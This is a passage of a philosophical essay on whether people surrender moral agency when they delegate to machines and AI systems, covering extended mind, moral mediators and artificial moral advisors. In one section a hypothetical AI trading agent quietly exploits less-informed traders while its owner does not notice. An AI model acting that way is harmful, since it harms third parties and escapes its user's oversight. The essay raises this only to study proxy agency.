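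The ticket and the safe home seem to work differently. Before the bakery had tickets, customers had to keep track of who came first and resist pushing in. The tickets do this for them, and if the machine breaks they will go back to squabbling. A child who recovers in a safe home keeps that recovery when she leaves. Magnani's term covers both devices that stand in for moral capacity and arrangements that build it, but only the second kind leaves people better able to cope without help. An AI system could do either. It might point out a short-tempered manager's cruel emails, or help him learn to recognise them himself. Neither use settles whether the system could ever count as part of him.

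People don't always lose something when an artefact stands in for a moral capacity, though. A queue ticket frees customers from watching one another, and a woman with number 41 can still let a man with a crying baby go first. That would be harder if the shop's till only worked in ticket order.

It also matters who sets up the mediator. An alcoholic who moves into a group home knows that he will want to drink, and arranges his surroundings to keep himself from drinking. An abused child placed in a home does not choose it, so other people have to judge whether it is good for the child, and some children's homes have been dreadful.

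### Handing over goals as well as means

De Mul distinguishes three stages in delegating moral agency, or what this report calls moral work, to machines. At the first stage, designers build moral values and norms into an artefact, as the makers of Latour's car did. At the second, people set the moral goal but leave the machine to find the means of reaching it. At the third, they delegate the goals as well. De Mul grants that information technology appears to undermine people's moral autonomy in several ways, so his claim that outsourcing can enhance it needs testing at each stage.

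Ana, the clothing buyer, is at the second stage because she wrote the principles her system applies. She would reach the third stage if she told it to make the firm ethical and let it decide whether that meant better wages, lower emissions or kinder treatment of sheep.

A user can have more say at a later stage than at an earlier one. The driver whose car keeps warning him to fasten his belt is at the first stage, and he has delegated nothing, because the values are those of the lawmakers and engineers. At the second stage, Ana's own values determine what the system looks for. They affect what happens in factories she could never have visited, so in her case De Mul's claim looks right. Outsourcing has given her more control over something she cares about, and she still decides what to care about.

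The claim is much less clearly true at the third stage. "Make the firm ethical" is still a goal, though a vague one. If Ana keeps that goal and can tell when the system is serving it badly, she has only given a less precise instruction and is still more or less at the second stage. If she keeps no goal of her own, the firm may become admirable, but she will not be governing it. Between these extremes, the less definite her goal is, the more the system determines the result and the less the result reflects what she wanted. Even her original rules left the system to determine some of the result, so there is no sharp line between delegating means and delegating goals, and a person could move from one to the other without noticing.

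De Mul's claim might still hold at the third stage if autonomy is a property of a whole life. Suppose a hospice nurse gives away a tenth of her salary and lets a system choose the causes, because she would rather spend her evenings thinking about her patients. She gives up some control over her giving to gain more over her nursing. If, on reflection, this is how she wants to live, it seems wrong to call her less autonomous overall. But this defence works only because she still sets her own goals elsewhere in her life, so it would not help the man who let his brother-in-law decide everything.

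She would also need to be able to find out where the money goes. *Freedom Agency and Information Technology* treats conflicts between algorithmic systems and autonomy as wrongs, so harm is not the only concern. These wrongs can occur when a system creates circumstances that people cannot reasonably endorse, or keeps them from information they are owed. The nurse's arrangement could pass both tests. Suppose, though, that the benefits office lets its system choose the aim of the hardship fund, and the system starts to favour families likely to find work soon over those in the greatest need. The staff may be glad to avoid an argument about priorities, but delegation does nothing for the autonomy of the claimants, who never agreed to the new aim and may not even know that it changed.

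### Moral agents or moral factors?

A machine that picks moral goals does something people normally expect only of moral agents. Some philosophers use the term "moral agent" much more broadly. Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson argued in 2004 that even a speed bump is a moral agent, because its designers directed it at cars and it enforces a moral rule. They did not count a pothole, which also slows cars, because nobody directed it at anything.

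Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, replies that the bump's purpose belongs to its planners, who intend the cars to slow down, and that the bump itself has no intentions. A driver who thinks the bump unfair can argue only with the planners. Brey thinks a good concept draws attention to something important without hiding something else, and he does not claim that "agent" has one true meaning. Calling the bump a moral agent draws attention to its influence but hides the fact that only people can deliberate about right and wrong and answer for what they do.

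Brey proposes the term "moral factor" for anything that helps to determine a moral outcome or how well someone behaves. Factors can be positive or negative, and intentional or accidental. If the aim is safe driving, a speed bump is an intentional positive factor and a pothole that slows traffic is an accidental one. Oil poured on the road to cause a crash is an intentional negative factor. Brey calls the study of how such factors combine "structural ethics", and he means it to supplement the ethics of individual conduct. To judge whether a surveillance camera respects people's privacy, one would look at the software, the guards who watch the screens, the rules they work under, and who can enter the room. Only people bear responsibility, but knowing how the factors combine helps to divide it among them.

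This way of thinking suits the benefits office well. The factors there include the system's accuracy, the number of cases per official and the difficulty of appealing. Hiring more staff might do more to restore human control than improving the software would. However, the term "moral factor" is broad enough to cover both the pothole and a system that decides ten thousand claims, and applying it to both does not by itself show which of them has taken control from anyone.

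Brey expects some future machines to deliberate about moral questions, explain their decisions and accept criticism. He would call them "quasi-moral agents" rather than full moral agents, because they would lack free will and could not feel blame. If he is right, such a machine could intelligently discuss the moral goals a person delegated to it, but could not share the responsibility.

Arzroomchilar and Novotný criticise Verbeek's view that intentions and freedom belong to combinations of people and things. They object that a person looking at a landscape through binoculars is the one looking, and the binoculars only make it possible. They add that a dense forest steers a walker much as a road steers a driver, and that on Verbeek's view a woman who kills an enemy with a stone from the ground is no different from one who uses a gun. So if artefacts can be partners in moral agency, trees and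 stones can be too. Finally, they object that Verbeek treats a knife and a self-driving car alike, although the car has to "decide" how to respond to traffic situations that nobody foresaw.

The binoculars comparison fits the ultrasound scan imperfectly, because the scan gives parents a decision to make as well as something to see. But the objection can be adapted, since the parents still make the decision that the scan makes necessary. Brey's terms can also accommodate the trees and stones. He accepts natural objects as moral factors, and he can still say that a scanning programme differs from a forest because people designed it and can change it. The complaint about the self-driving car matters most for AI, because an account that describes a knife and an adaptive machine in the same terms will not help anyone tell when a tool has begun to make choices that its user once made.

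### Mediated, but by whom?

Verbeek has said that his critics misread him. Arzroomchilar and Novotný report that he said in 2014 that he does not credit technologies in themselves with the kind of agency people have. They answer that his theory gives him no way to draw this distinction. That seems too harsh, because in the ultrasound paper he writes that artefacts have no minds, cannot act deliberately and are not free, and that the parents can still reflect and decide. But he also calls moral decisions a "joint effort" of people and artefacts, without making clear how much each contributes.

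Verbeek has a better reply to people who want to keep technology out of moral life. Opponents of speed limiters in cars complain that the limiters would solve moral problems for people and make drivers morally lazy. Verbeek points out that technology already influences drivers without limiters, since powerful engines, wide roads and gentle bends tempt them to go too fast. Rejecting the limiter would leave those temptations in place, so he thinks it more responsible to give technology's influence a desirable form. He understands freedom as a person's ability to relate to the things that shape her, rather than as the absence of such things.

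This is convincing as an argument against comparing people who use machines with people who decide entirely on their own, because nobody decides that way. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, calls absolute human self-sovereignty a fantasy. Someone who doesn't consult a chatbot has still learned her moral words from other people and drives on roads that others laid out. If a machine is a better influence than those she would otherwise have been under, its influence on her is no objection.

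But it does not follow that every kind of influence leaves her in charge. Verbeek's own definition of freedom suggests that this depends on whether she can relate to the influence. A driver can see a speed bump, knows what it is for, and can take another street or write to the council. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by ordering results. A user who never sees a page because it was ranked too low can hardly relate to it.

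Latour's seat belt alarm and automatic seat belt differ in a similar way. Both helped enforce a law that he says he had freely accepted, and both probably made him safer. He could put up with the alarm's noise or pay a mechanic to disconnect it, but he could avoid wearing the automatic belt only by driving with the door open.

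## When is a machine part of the person who uses it?

A woman who remembers that her friend cannot eat nuts, and leaves them out of the cake, has not surrendered the decision to her memory, because her memory is part of her. Some philosophers think a device can be part of a person in the same way. Latour's seat belt acted on him from outside, but if a device were part of its user, she could not surrender moral power to it, because it would not be separate from her.

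### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers made the best-known case for this idea in *The Extended Mind* (1998), using two imaginary people. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to know in a notebook he carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and sets off too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she stopped to recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what a stored memory does for Inga.

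Hernández-Orallo and Vold (2019) stress in *AI Extenders* that extended cognition, on which things outside the head can be part of a person's thinking just as her brain is, is a stronger claim than the rival "embedded" view. On the embedded view, Otto's notebook causes some of his thinking but is not a component of it, in the same way that a lamp helps a person to read without being part of her mind.

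Clark and Chalmers did not want every phone book to count as part of its owner's mind, so they set four conditions, which Otto's notebook meets. Otto always has the notebook with him and seldom acts without it. He can get at the information easily. He automatically believes what he reads there. And he consciously accepted each entry, which is why it is there. Clark and Chalmers had doubts about this last condition, since people may pick up some beliefs without consciously accepting them.

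The last condition matters a great deal for AI. Otto wrote the address himself, whereas a chatbot composes an answer its user has never seen. When Ben asked whether to forgive his brother and got a yes, he was not looking up something he already believed. If we keep the condition, a chatbot's fresh advice is not part of the user's mind, even if she consults it every hour. Without it, anything she reads there and believes at once might be part of her mind.

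Clark and Chalmers require a user to believe a device's contents automatically before the device can count as part of the user's mind, yet such belief is very close to what Shaw and Nave called "cognitive surrender". People do trust their own memories without checking them, and their memories are often wrong. But anyone who found Otto's notebook could change the address in it, and nobody could do that to Inga's memory. The philosopher Robert Clowes has proposed that a device should count only if its user can check and revise what it contains. That would give Otto some protection, but the notebook would work less like a memory the more he checked it.

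### One extended agent or two agents

Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as something outside a person, physical or virtual, that is coupled to her to enable or improve her thinking, "such that all – or more than – its positive effect is lost" when it is absent. The words "more than" cover users whose own skill fades while they rely on the device. The definition excludes a rule of thumb, because someone who has learned one has it in her head, and a drug that sharpens attention, because it works inside the brain. An AI-extender is a cognitive extender that uses AI.

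They write A for the person and E for the device. A[E] is a single agent, the person extended by the device, while A + E is a pair working together. Their example is translation. Someone who feeds a whole novel into a translation program and accepts the output has outsourced the job. Someone who works with the program regularly learns where it fails, gives it the easy passages and corrects the sentences that make no sense. If she knows even a little of both languages, the result can be much better than either could produce alone, and she is an A[E]. If she studies the program's solutions until she can produce them herself, she has learned something and no longer needs the program.

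The boundary between extension and collaboration is less clear than the notation makes it look. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say that E's lack of autonomy is crucial, because otherwise A and E would be collaborating. Yet they also allow that a parent, who is autonomous, can extend a child. They were writing in 2019, mostly about tools that wait for the user's next action. The software agents of 2026 can carry out long tasks without waiting, which makes them look more like collaborators (A + E), however well they know their users.

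Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, their argument may not apply to most of the delegation that worries people. Ana, the clothing buyer, cannot correct her system as the translator does, because she cannot read the reports it reads. The benefits staff who approve refusals unread have let the system replace them, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold write as A ← E. The founder who left her fortune to a trust is dead, so there is no person left to extend. Ben's case might have counted as extension if he had spent an evening arguing against the draft to his brother and rewriting it, but he sent it unchanged.

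### Six people and their devices

Telakivi and colleagues ask how closely coupled devices would affect a person's standing as a moral agent. For each of their three conditions of moral agency, they imagine one person who meets it because of a device and another who stops meeting it because of one.

| Condition | Someone whose device supplies it | Someone whose device removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable of free choice | Mari, with an impulse-control shirt | Reko, with a cognitive assistant |
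| Able to deliberate in light of moral reasons | Riku, with a helmet that reads emotions | Jari, with a memory enhancer |
| Motivated and able to act on that deliberation | Lisa, with a motivation pump | Sari, with a moral enhancer |

Telakivi and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that Mari's borderline personality disorder is so severe that she cannot choose freely when her emotions run high. Her shirt improves her concentration and impulse control enough that she can. Riku's helmet lets him notice when he has upset his friends. Before he wore it, they had reason to excuse him for not noticing. Now he is responsible for how he responds, and they may fairly blame him. Lisa's pump only partly fits Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition of an extender, because it works partly through chemicals that act on the brain, which they exclude.

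Jari wants to become a better person, and his enhancer restores memories he had long lost. Then it starts to malfunction and, much as chatbots make up facts, shows him vivid images of events that never happened. Suppose it shows him his sister refusing to visit him in hospital, when she actually came every day. He could then treat her unjustly even if he reasoned flawlessly about what he owes her.

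Jari, Reko and Sari would probably all recover if they gave up their devices. Telakivi and colleagues warn that this may be hard, because such devices can be addictive and old habits take more willpower. Jari might be stuck with his false past for good.

These cases are thought experiments, and nobody has tested how the shirt affects a real patient's freedom of choice. The philosophers who imagined the devices also decided how well each would work, so the cases can show that a device could supply or remove a condition, but not how often real devices do so. The closest existing device they mention, designed in 2010, is a wristband linked to a heart-rate belt. It can detect when a child with ADHD is heading for an outburst and suggest ways to calm down.

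They base a seventh character on it. Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, bullies his teammates when he is anxious and his head is "full of ants". With enormous effort he sometimes stops himself, and his coach praises him for it. Then a smartwatch starts to warn him in time, and he behaves much better with much less strain. Telakivi and colleagues address whether he now deserves less credit by arguing that, without the watch, a duty that is easy and ordinary for others is beyond the call of duty for him. If so, the praise may well stop, but only because leaving his teammates alone has become as unremarkable for him as it is for everyone else.

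### Good devices inside, bad devices outside

Telakivi and colleagues notice an odd difference between the helpful and harmful devices in their six cases. They readily say that a person and a helpful device together make up a moral agent. When the device is harmful, it seems more natural to say that the person is the agent and the device is stopping him from acting as one. Mari's shirt therefore counts as part of the agent but Reko's assistant does not, although each is coupled to its user and does some of that person's thinking.

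Their defence is that describing a cognitive system is a different task from identifying an agent. A cognitive scientist might draw the same diagram for Mari with her shirt and Reko with his phone. But a moral agent is whatever has the three capacities, so its boundary should include the parts that supply them. Mari's shirt is part of the agent because it supplies one of these capacities, while Reko's assistant is not, because it suppresses one.

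This is coherent, and people sort other things by their effects too, as when they call foxglove extract a medicine in one dose and a poison in another. But if "medicine" means a substance that does patients good, a doctor cannot show that a drug is safe by calling it a medicine. Likewise, calling Reko's assistant part of him cannot show that he has surrendered nothing. We would first have to find out whether he still makes his own choices, and the label would then add no information.

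Reko had the same app and the same wearables before and after he stopped feeling in charge, and he depended on them more afterwards. If the assistant was part of him in the first week but not by the spring, that was because of what had happened to his choices, so we cannot judge whether his choices were safe by asking whether the assistant was part of him. If effects determine whether a device is part of its user, a traveller's app could also stop being part of him when he enters another country. Telakivi and colleagues point out that a face-recognition app could be very useful to someone in the EU who cannot recognise faces, and very dangerous to someone living under an authoritarian government.

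It is also unclear whether Reko is still a moral agent. Telakivi and colleagues first conclude that the device "undermined his status as a moral agent", but when they defend the asymmetry, they describe the harmful cases as ones in which technology suppresses a moral agent who is still there. The difference might matter to his friends, because it makes little sense to resent the ready-made replies he sends them if he is no longer an agent in this part of his life. If he is still an agent but the app is interfering, he may at least owe it to them to delete it.

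Mari's case raises the same problem in reverse. One could say that she was a moral agent all along, that her disorder prevented her from acting as one, and that the shirt removed the obstacle. Ilari's coach took a similar view of him when he blamed the condition rather than the boy. On this view, the shirt didn't need to be part of Mari.

One solution is to define extension by how closely the device is coupled to its user, regardless of how it affects her, as Clark and Chalmers's conditions do. Under these conditions, if Otto copies the address down wrongly, the false belief is still his. Jari's enhancer might also meet them if he used it constantly and trusted it, at least if we drop the requirement that he accepted each item in the past. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition is less neutral because it counts a device as an extender only if it has a positive effect.

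Neither approach does much to support the argument "I have surrendered nothing, because the machine is part of me." If only helpful devices count as parts of a person, someone who argues this is assuming what she needs to prove. If closely coupled devices count whether or not they help, a part of her can take away her capacity or control, as a brain tumour can.

### Does it matter where the boundary lies?

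The philosopher Michael Wheeler has suggested retreating to the embedded view in certain risky cases, and Telakivi and colleagues consider doing this for Reko, Jari and Sari. But deciding which cases are risky would again require looking at what the devices do. Telakivi and colleagues also report the view of Clowes, Paul Smart and Richard Heersmink that the biggest questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation stay the same whichever view is right. Supporters of the extended view can still object that their rivals overlook how personal it is to tamper with something a person thinks with, and their rivals can object that they treat a gadget as if it were a person.

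Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza think the boundary matters morally. They argue that the law should protect a deeply integrated device as it protects a part of the body. They also think it would be unjust to hold someone fully responsible for failing at a task when she has suddenly lost the device she always used for it. The extended view makes sense of these judgments, and they count that in its favour. Cassinadri (2022) replies in *Moral Reasons Not to Posit Extended Cognitive Systems* that extended cognition has substantive moral implications only when combined with further assumptions.

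Whether something is part of a person does not seem to settle how wrong it is to take it. A thief who takes a blind man's cane does something much worse than stealing a stick, and a court can say so without deciding whether the cane is part of the man. A barber removes part of his customer's body and does him no wrong. Similarly, we can't tell whether a woman has surrendered anything to a device just from knowing that it is part of her. We would need another premise, for example that every part of a person serves her ends, and Jari's case is a good reason to doubt that one.

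One can also accept everything Clark and Chalmers say about Otto's memory and still deny that the notebook is part of Otto the agent. On this view, an autonomous agent must be aware of her own intentions and experience herself as the source of her actions, and only the human being can do that. Chalmers himself has argued that consciousness, unlike memory, does not extend into the notebook, because its contents have to reach Otto through his eyes before he can use them. If Otto committed a burglary and could remember it only by reading his notes, a court that convicted him would imprison Otto, not the combination of Otto and his notebook, because only Otto could understand what he had done.

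This view removes the asymmetry. Mari's shirt and Reko's assistant are both outside the agent, and they differ only in that one helps its user choose and the other gets in the way. The view also keeps responsibility with somebody who can bear it. But it is no more reassuring about surrender than the extended view. If a stranger had written half the entries in Otto's notebook, Otto would still be the only agent present, but the stranger would decide much of what he did.

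### Whose purposes does the device serve?

Noller (2024), in *Extended human agency*, is more hopeful. He treats AI as an extension of human action, rather than as a mere tool or something like a person. He reasons that intelligence is the capacity to realise purposes, and that an AI system always gets its purposes from outside, ultimately from autonomous human beings. Its algorithms and the data it learns from also come from humans. He therefore holds people ultimately responsible for the purposes it serves. He grants that improper use can restrict human agency instead of extending it, so he too has to consider how a system affects people before calling it an extension.

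"Human purposes" can also be those of different people. Millions of people wrote the text that a chatbot learned from, a company decided what to train it to do, and one user is asking it about her mother. If the company's aims conflict with the user's, the chatbot might extend the company's agency at her expense while still extending human agency.

In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) discusses several critics who make this point. (The four Es are the claims that thinking is embodied, embedded, enactive and extended.) Haraldsen argues that older aids to thought, such as the art of memory, served their users' goals, whereas many digital systems advance corporate interests that may conflict with those of their users. Slaby writes of "mind invasion", in which a person's surroundings shape her feelings and conduct, often against her previous inclinations.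 Aagaard accuses theorists of a "dogma of harmony", the assumption that people and their devices cooperate. A person can be closely coupled to a device without the two cooperating, as when a man keeps reaching for his phone against his better judgment.

Otto owned his notebook, but Reko's assistant presumably has a manufacturer, who could change it overnight and might profit if he answered more messages. The notation A[E] leaves out the manufacturer. Hernández-Orallo and Vold saw a related danger: if people regard a user as extended by a tool and still in control, she will plausibly remain responsible, and the developer's share of the responsibility may be diluted. A company could therefore benefit from persuading its customers that its product is part of them.

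By 2025 Noller holds that responsibility must concern "the human–AI ensemble", and locates it in the patterns of interaction between people and systems. This usefully reminds us to examine the training data and the design as well as the user. But someone would still have to work out which people in the ensemble should apologise to Reko's friends or pay compensation, since a pattern of interaction can't do either.

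### When a machine's acts feel like one's own

*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft, concerns users who, unlike Reko and Sari, get no warning that something is wrong. It describes an investor whose AI agent has learned from three years of her transactions to trade as she would. The results track her targets, and she never overrides it. When the market tightens, the agent begins to exploit thinly traded securities in ways that hurt less-informed traders. She may be able to see the trades, but they look like her own competent strategy, so it does not occur to her to ask whether they are wrong.

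The draft's name for her condition is "proxy agency", which means experiencing an AI system's actions as continuous with one's own will. The proposed cause is how easily the system's choices match what the user already had in mind. Some support comes from an experiment by Valérian Chambon and Patrick Haggard (2012), in which people felt more in control of an action when a compatible cue had primed them for it, even though they performed the movement no better. But the experiment studied physical movements, which are very different from a trading strategy.

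On this theory, people would feel less like the author of the results as a generic system takes over more of the work. With a personalised system, the feeling would hold steady or even grow for a while, then probably drop once the system acts entirely alone. Users would also be slow to step in when a personalised system turns harmful, because its conduct still feels like theirs. The draft reports no tests of these predictions. Some of them are also fairly loose, since a feeling of authorship that levelled off instead of dropping could still fit the theory. A finding that personalisation made no difference to the feeling would be strong evidence against the theory.

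We don't need an experiment to see the distinction behind the theory, which is between feeling in control and being in control. A small boy in the back seat with a toy steering wheel may feel that he is driving, especially if his father turns left whenever he does. The investor has more control than the boy, because she has the authority to stop the agent and presumably a button to do so. But as long as she sees no reason to press it, the agent determines how she treats other traders, even though she feels that the strategy is hers.

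People can also control an action without feeling that they are its source. The chatbot users who regretted the messages they had sent, and wrote that "it wasn't me", could have changed every word before sending them. This is a difficulty for accounts of agency that make the feeling central. Whether someone has the feeling on a given occasion is poor evidence of who decided what, though perhaps nobody can be an agent without ever having it.

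A better test is whether the machine's behaviour would change if its user changed her mind. The investor could tell her agent to stop profiting from people who know less than she does, and check a week later whether its trades have changed. She could also show the trades to a friend who shares her values but did not help train the agent. But she has to think of these checks, and if the theory is right, the better the agent imitates her, the less likely she is to do so.

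## Does following a machine's moral advice replace one's own judgment?

An adviser, unlike the investor's trading agent, leaves the action to someone else. Suppose Nora sees her best friend's husband kissing another woman and asks a chatbot whether to tell her friend. Only Nora can act on the answer, so she keeps control of what happens. But if she follows the chatbot's advice, and would have done the opposite had it advised that, it is hard to see what her own judgment contributed.

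### What three designs leave to the user

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that gives a person moral advice or helps her reason about a moral choice. Philosophers proposed several designs before ordinary chatbots could do either well. Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers sorted the proposals by how much of the thinking each leaves to the user.

At one extreme, which they call exhaustive enhancement, the system makes the moral judgment, and either the person or the system carries it out. Nora would describe what she saw and get the answer "Tell her". Anyone else in her position would get the same answer, whatever they believed about friendship or marriage. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, object that ethicists disagree about which moral theory such a system should apply. They add that people who do the right thing because a machine worked it out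 do not get better at moral reasoning themselves.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, describe a man who cares about the environment and has an empty cup to throw away, but doesn't know whether the nearest bin goes to an efficient recycling plant. He has the values he needs but lacks the facts and the time to find them, so their advisor would find the facts for him. Its advice always has the form "if *these* are your principles", then you ought to do this. They modelled it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no favourites, feels no passion and never contradicts himself. Firth meant his observer to define what is moral for everyone, whereas their advisor leaves that to the user.

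Nora probably has no list of principles to enter, so the advisor could ask her what she would think right in various situations and work out rules from her answers. If those rules rank honesty between friends above minding her own business, the advisor would recommend telling, and it might rank some alternatives, such as speaking to the husband first. A colleague who thinks outsiders should stay out of other people's marriages could describe the same situation and get the opposite advice.

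Lara and Deckers themselves propose a Socratic assistant, which would not tell Nora what to do. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara describes an expanded version, SocrAI, which would continually question its user to help her get better at evaluating moral beliefs. It might ask Nora how sure she is of what she saw, whether she would want to know in her friend's place, and why she would hesitate less if the husband had stolen money.

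According to *AI Moral Enhancement*, besides asking questions, the assistant would supply facts, clarify concepts, check the logic of the user's arguments and assess whether her judgment is ethically plausible. This last task is hard to do neutrally, because an assistant that calls Nora's view implausible has taken a position on right and wrong. Its questions can also steer her, for instance if it asks three times about her friend's right to know and never about her friend's children.

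A present-day chatbot can fill any of these roles. Nora can ask it for a verdict, give it her principles, or tell it to question her without giving its opinion. To that extent, she chooses the design each time she types a prompt, and asking for a verdict takes the least effort.

### Advice from one's own principles

Galatolo and colleagues worry that an advisor built on the user's own principles could become an echo chamber. A man who believes that wives should obey their husbands would get efficient help in living by that belief. Giubilini and Savulescu foresaw the problem and proposed that a panel of experts choose moral filters, which would stop the advisor from recommending killing or theft, for example. Galatolo and colleagues reply that deciding where to draw such lines already means taking a side in ethics. That is true, but as Giubilini and Savulescu point out, liberal societies draw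 such lines all the time. A more practical problem is that filters that nearly everyone could accept might fail to block the man's belief about wives.

Giubilini and Savulescu's better reply is that people often do not know what their principles imply. Someone who tells the advisor that she wants to do as much good as possible, counting everyone equally, may learn that her principle requires her to give away most of her income. She might then give a third, which is more than she had ever considered, or decide that she does not hold that principle after all. Philosophers call this back-and-forth adjustment of principles and judgments about cases "reflective equilibrium". Advice that only echoed her would not start that process, because it would contain nothing she hadn't already said. But the process depends on her taking the unwelcome answer seriously, and she could just as easily edit her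 principles until the advice became comfortable.

*Artificial Moral Advisors* (Liu, Moore and colleagues, 2022) makes a more basic objection, that people do not have a stable set of principles to enter. Their values shift with experience, and their judgments depend on how someone describes the situation. According to Liu and colleagues, a person is never free enough of bias to tell the advisor her "true" values. If Nora's own boyfriend lied to her last night, she may rate honesty much higher than she will in a month. Principles also conflict. A rule against racial discrimination could clash with a user's wish to favour minority-owned shops. Giubilini and Savulescu expect cases that call for breaking a basic rule to be rare, but Liu and colleagues think moral values conflict every day. They also think it is useful that people's priorities shift, because situations differ in ways that no fixed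 ranking anticipates.

This objection is damaging to an advisor that records a person's values once and applies them for years, but less so to one that asks her each time. It also applies to Nora's unaided judgment, which varies with her mood just as her answers to the advisor would. An advisor that kept a record could at least show her that she said something different in March. She would then have to decide which opinion was better.

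Giubilini and Savulescu, writing with three others in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), later accepted that people's values change and are often not explicit. They proposed a personalised language model that would learn its user's values indirectly. Nora would not have to fill in the questionnaire, but she would find it harder to dispute a principle the model inferred from her old messages than one she typed in herself. If she has always avoided awkward conversations out of timidity, the model might wrongly infer that she values discretion.

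Galatolo and colleagues would have the model start from abstract values such as loyalty and work out what each requires in a particular case. For Nora, the model would list the things she could do and their likely consequences. It might then derive from loyalty the precept that her friend should not be the last to know, check each consequence against that precept, and show its reasoning. The precept applies only to this situation, so the design avoids fixed rules. The team tested open models on this kind of reasoning in 2025, and results varied widely among them. The models were weakest at abductive reasoning, which means finding the most plausible explanation rather than deducing one. Those results are weak evidence of how the leading systems of late 2026 would perform.

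Lara and Deckers also object that Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor leaves its user too passive, because her only decision is whether to obey. Liu and colleagues answer that she has more options, since she can accept the advice without thinking, follow it only when it suits her, ignore it, or ask someone else. They compare her to the young man in Jean-Paul Sartre's story who could not decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother. Sartre thought that people who choose an advisor have already half chosen the advice. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that a user might pick a Catholic advisor or a utilitarian one, and someone who picks the Catholic one has a fair idea of what it will say about divorce. Her choice involves some judgment of her own, but it also makes the advisor more likely to repeat what she already believes.

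### Why moral deference seems odd

If a doctor tells Nora that her thyroid is underactive, she takes the pills, and nobody thinks less of her for being unable to explain what a thyroid does. If she told her friend about the hotel and could give no reason except that a chatbot had advised her to, her friend would find that strange. Howell noticed the same difference between relying on maps and relying on Google Morals, and Covaci (2019) finds it even when the moral adviser is a reliable expert. Philosophers call a person's say-so "testimony" and disagree about whether anything is wrong with deferring to it on moral matters.

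The puzzle concerns only some moral advice. The philosopher Sarah McGrath distinguishes pure moral deference from impure deference, in which a person defers only because someone else knows more non-moral facts. The man with the cup defers impurely, because he already thinks he should recycle and needs to know about a bin. Much of what Giubilini and Savulescu want from their advisor would involve only impure deference, which hardly anyone objects to. Nora's deference would be pure if she knew all the relevant facts about the marriage and still let the chatbot settle whether loyalty requires her to speak.

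On one explanation, people cannot tell who the moral experts are, or there are none. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, reports that McGrath has also suggested that the oddness shows we do not really believe in moral facts. On another explanation, which Hills (2013) considers in *Moral Testimony*, people should try to gain and use moral understanding instead of trusting what others tell them. If the chatbot is right that Nora should tell, she may come to know this by trusting it. But if she doesn't see why she should tell, she will not know what to do if it turns out that the affair ended two years ago, and she will have nothing to say when her friend asks why she came.

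Fileva doubts that missing understanding is the whole explanation, because people often rely on moral intuitions they cannot explain, and few philosophers object. She also considers David Enoch's suggestion that moral judgment should come with the right feelings, which deference does not supply. She answers that a person may judge a disaster in a distant country to be terrible without feeling distraught, and nobody finds fault with that judgment.

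Other philosophers deny that moral testimony is special. Paulina Sliwa argues, as do Daniel Groll and Jason Decker, that it can give people moral knowledge much as other testimony gives them other knowledge. There is something wrong with a man who needs to be told that burning cats for fun is wrong, but there is also something wrong with a man who needs to be told that two and two make four. Both lack knowledge everyone should have. On harder questions, these philosophers think, a person can defer and still be a perfectly good moral agent. Enoch adds that when the stakes are high, getting the answer right can matter more than any reason against deferring. If Nora is likely to misjudge the matter, her insistence on thinking for herself puts her friend at risk.

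I find Fileva's moderate position more convincing than either a ban on moral deference or the claim that nothing is odd about it.

She holds that moral deference is "guilty until proven innocent", meaning that people need a reason to defer, though they sometimes have one. No such presumption applies to ordinary non-moral reasoning. Nora can let someone else at the table work out the tip just because it is convenient, but if she lets someone else work out whether to tell her friend, people expect her to have tried first.

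Fileva's own explanation concerns the community more than the individual. She thinks our unease comes from a commitment to governing moral life together, which requires people to contribute their own reasoning. This matters more when the adviser is a machine that millions use. Ten friends who each thought about the hotel might raise ten different considerations and argue about them, but if they all asked the same chatbot, they might all raise the same ones.

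Another moderate view is that judging for oneself is part of an ideal of moral agency, so there is always a reason not to defer, though other reasons can outweigh it. A further one is that testimony can never be the basis for a person's moral judgment, but can give her grounds to suspect that she has made a mistake. On that view, if Nora has decided to keep quiet and the chatbot recommends telling, she should reconsider, but not simply switch.

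Nora can also learn from advice without deferring to it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, compare telling someone that it is raining with pointing at the window. Someone who looks out sees the rain and no longer has to trust anyone. Suppose the chatbot points out that Nora's friend is about to sell her flat to pay the husband's debts, which Nora mentioned but did not connect with the affair. Once Nora sees the connection, it no longer matters whether the chatbot is reliable. The paper calls a system that works this way an inspiration machine, and favours Socratic designs for that reason. However, Nora can learn this way only what she is able to see for herself.

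### Replacing one's reasons or weighing them

Someone who thinks deference is sometimes right still has to decide how much weight to give an adviser's verdict. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares two views. Under preemption, the verdict of a recognised authority replaces a person's own reasons, while under the total-evidence view, the person weighs the verdict together with those reasons. Lange discusses expert judgment in fields such as medicine and finance, so applying either view to moral advice extends it beyond the paper's subject.

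The track-record argument for preemption is that if the advisor is right more often than Nora, she is more likely to be wrong than right each time she overrules it. But this holds only on average, and some of her judgments may be much better than others. Suppose that in 100 moral decisions she would be right 70 times and the advisor 80 times. She feels sure in half of the cases and is guessing in the other half.

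| | Right on her own | Right if she always follows the advisor | Right if she follows it only when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases where she feels sure | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| 50 cases where she is guessing | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| All 100 cases | 70 | 80 | 85 |

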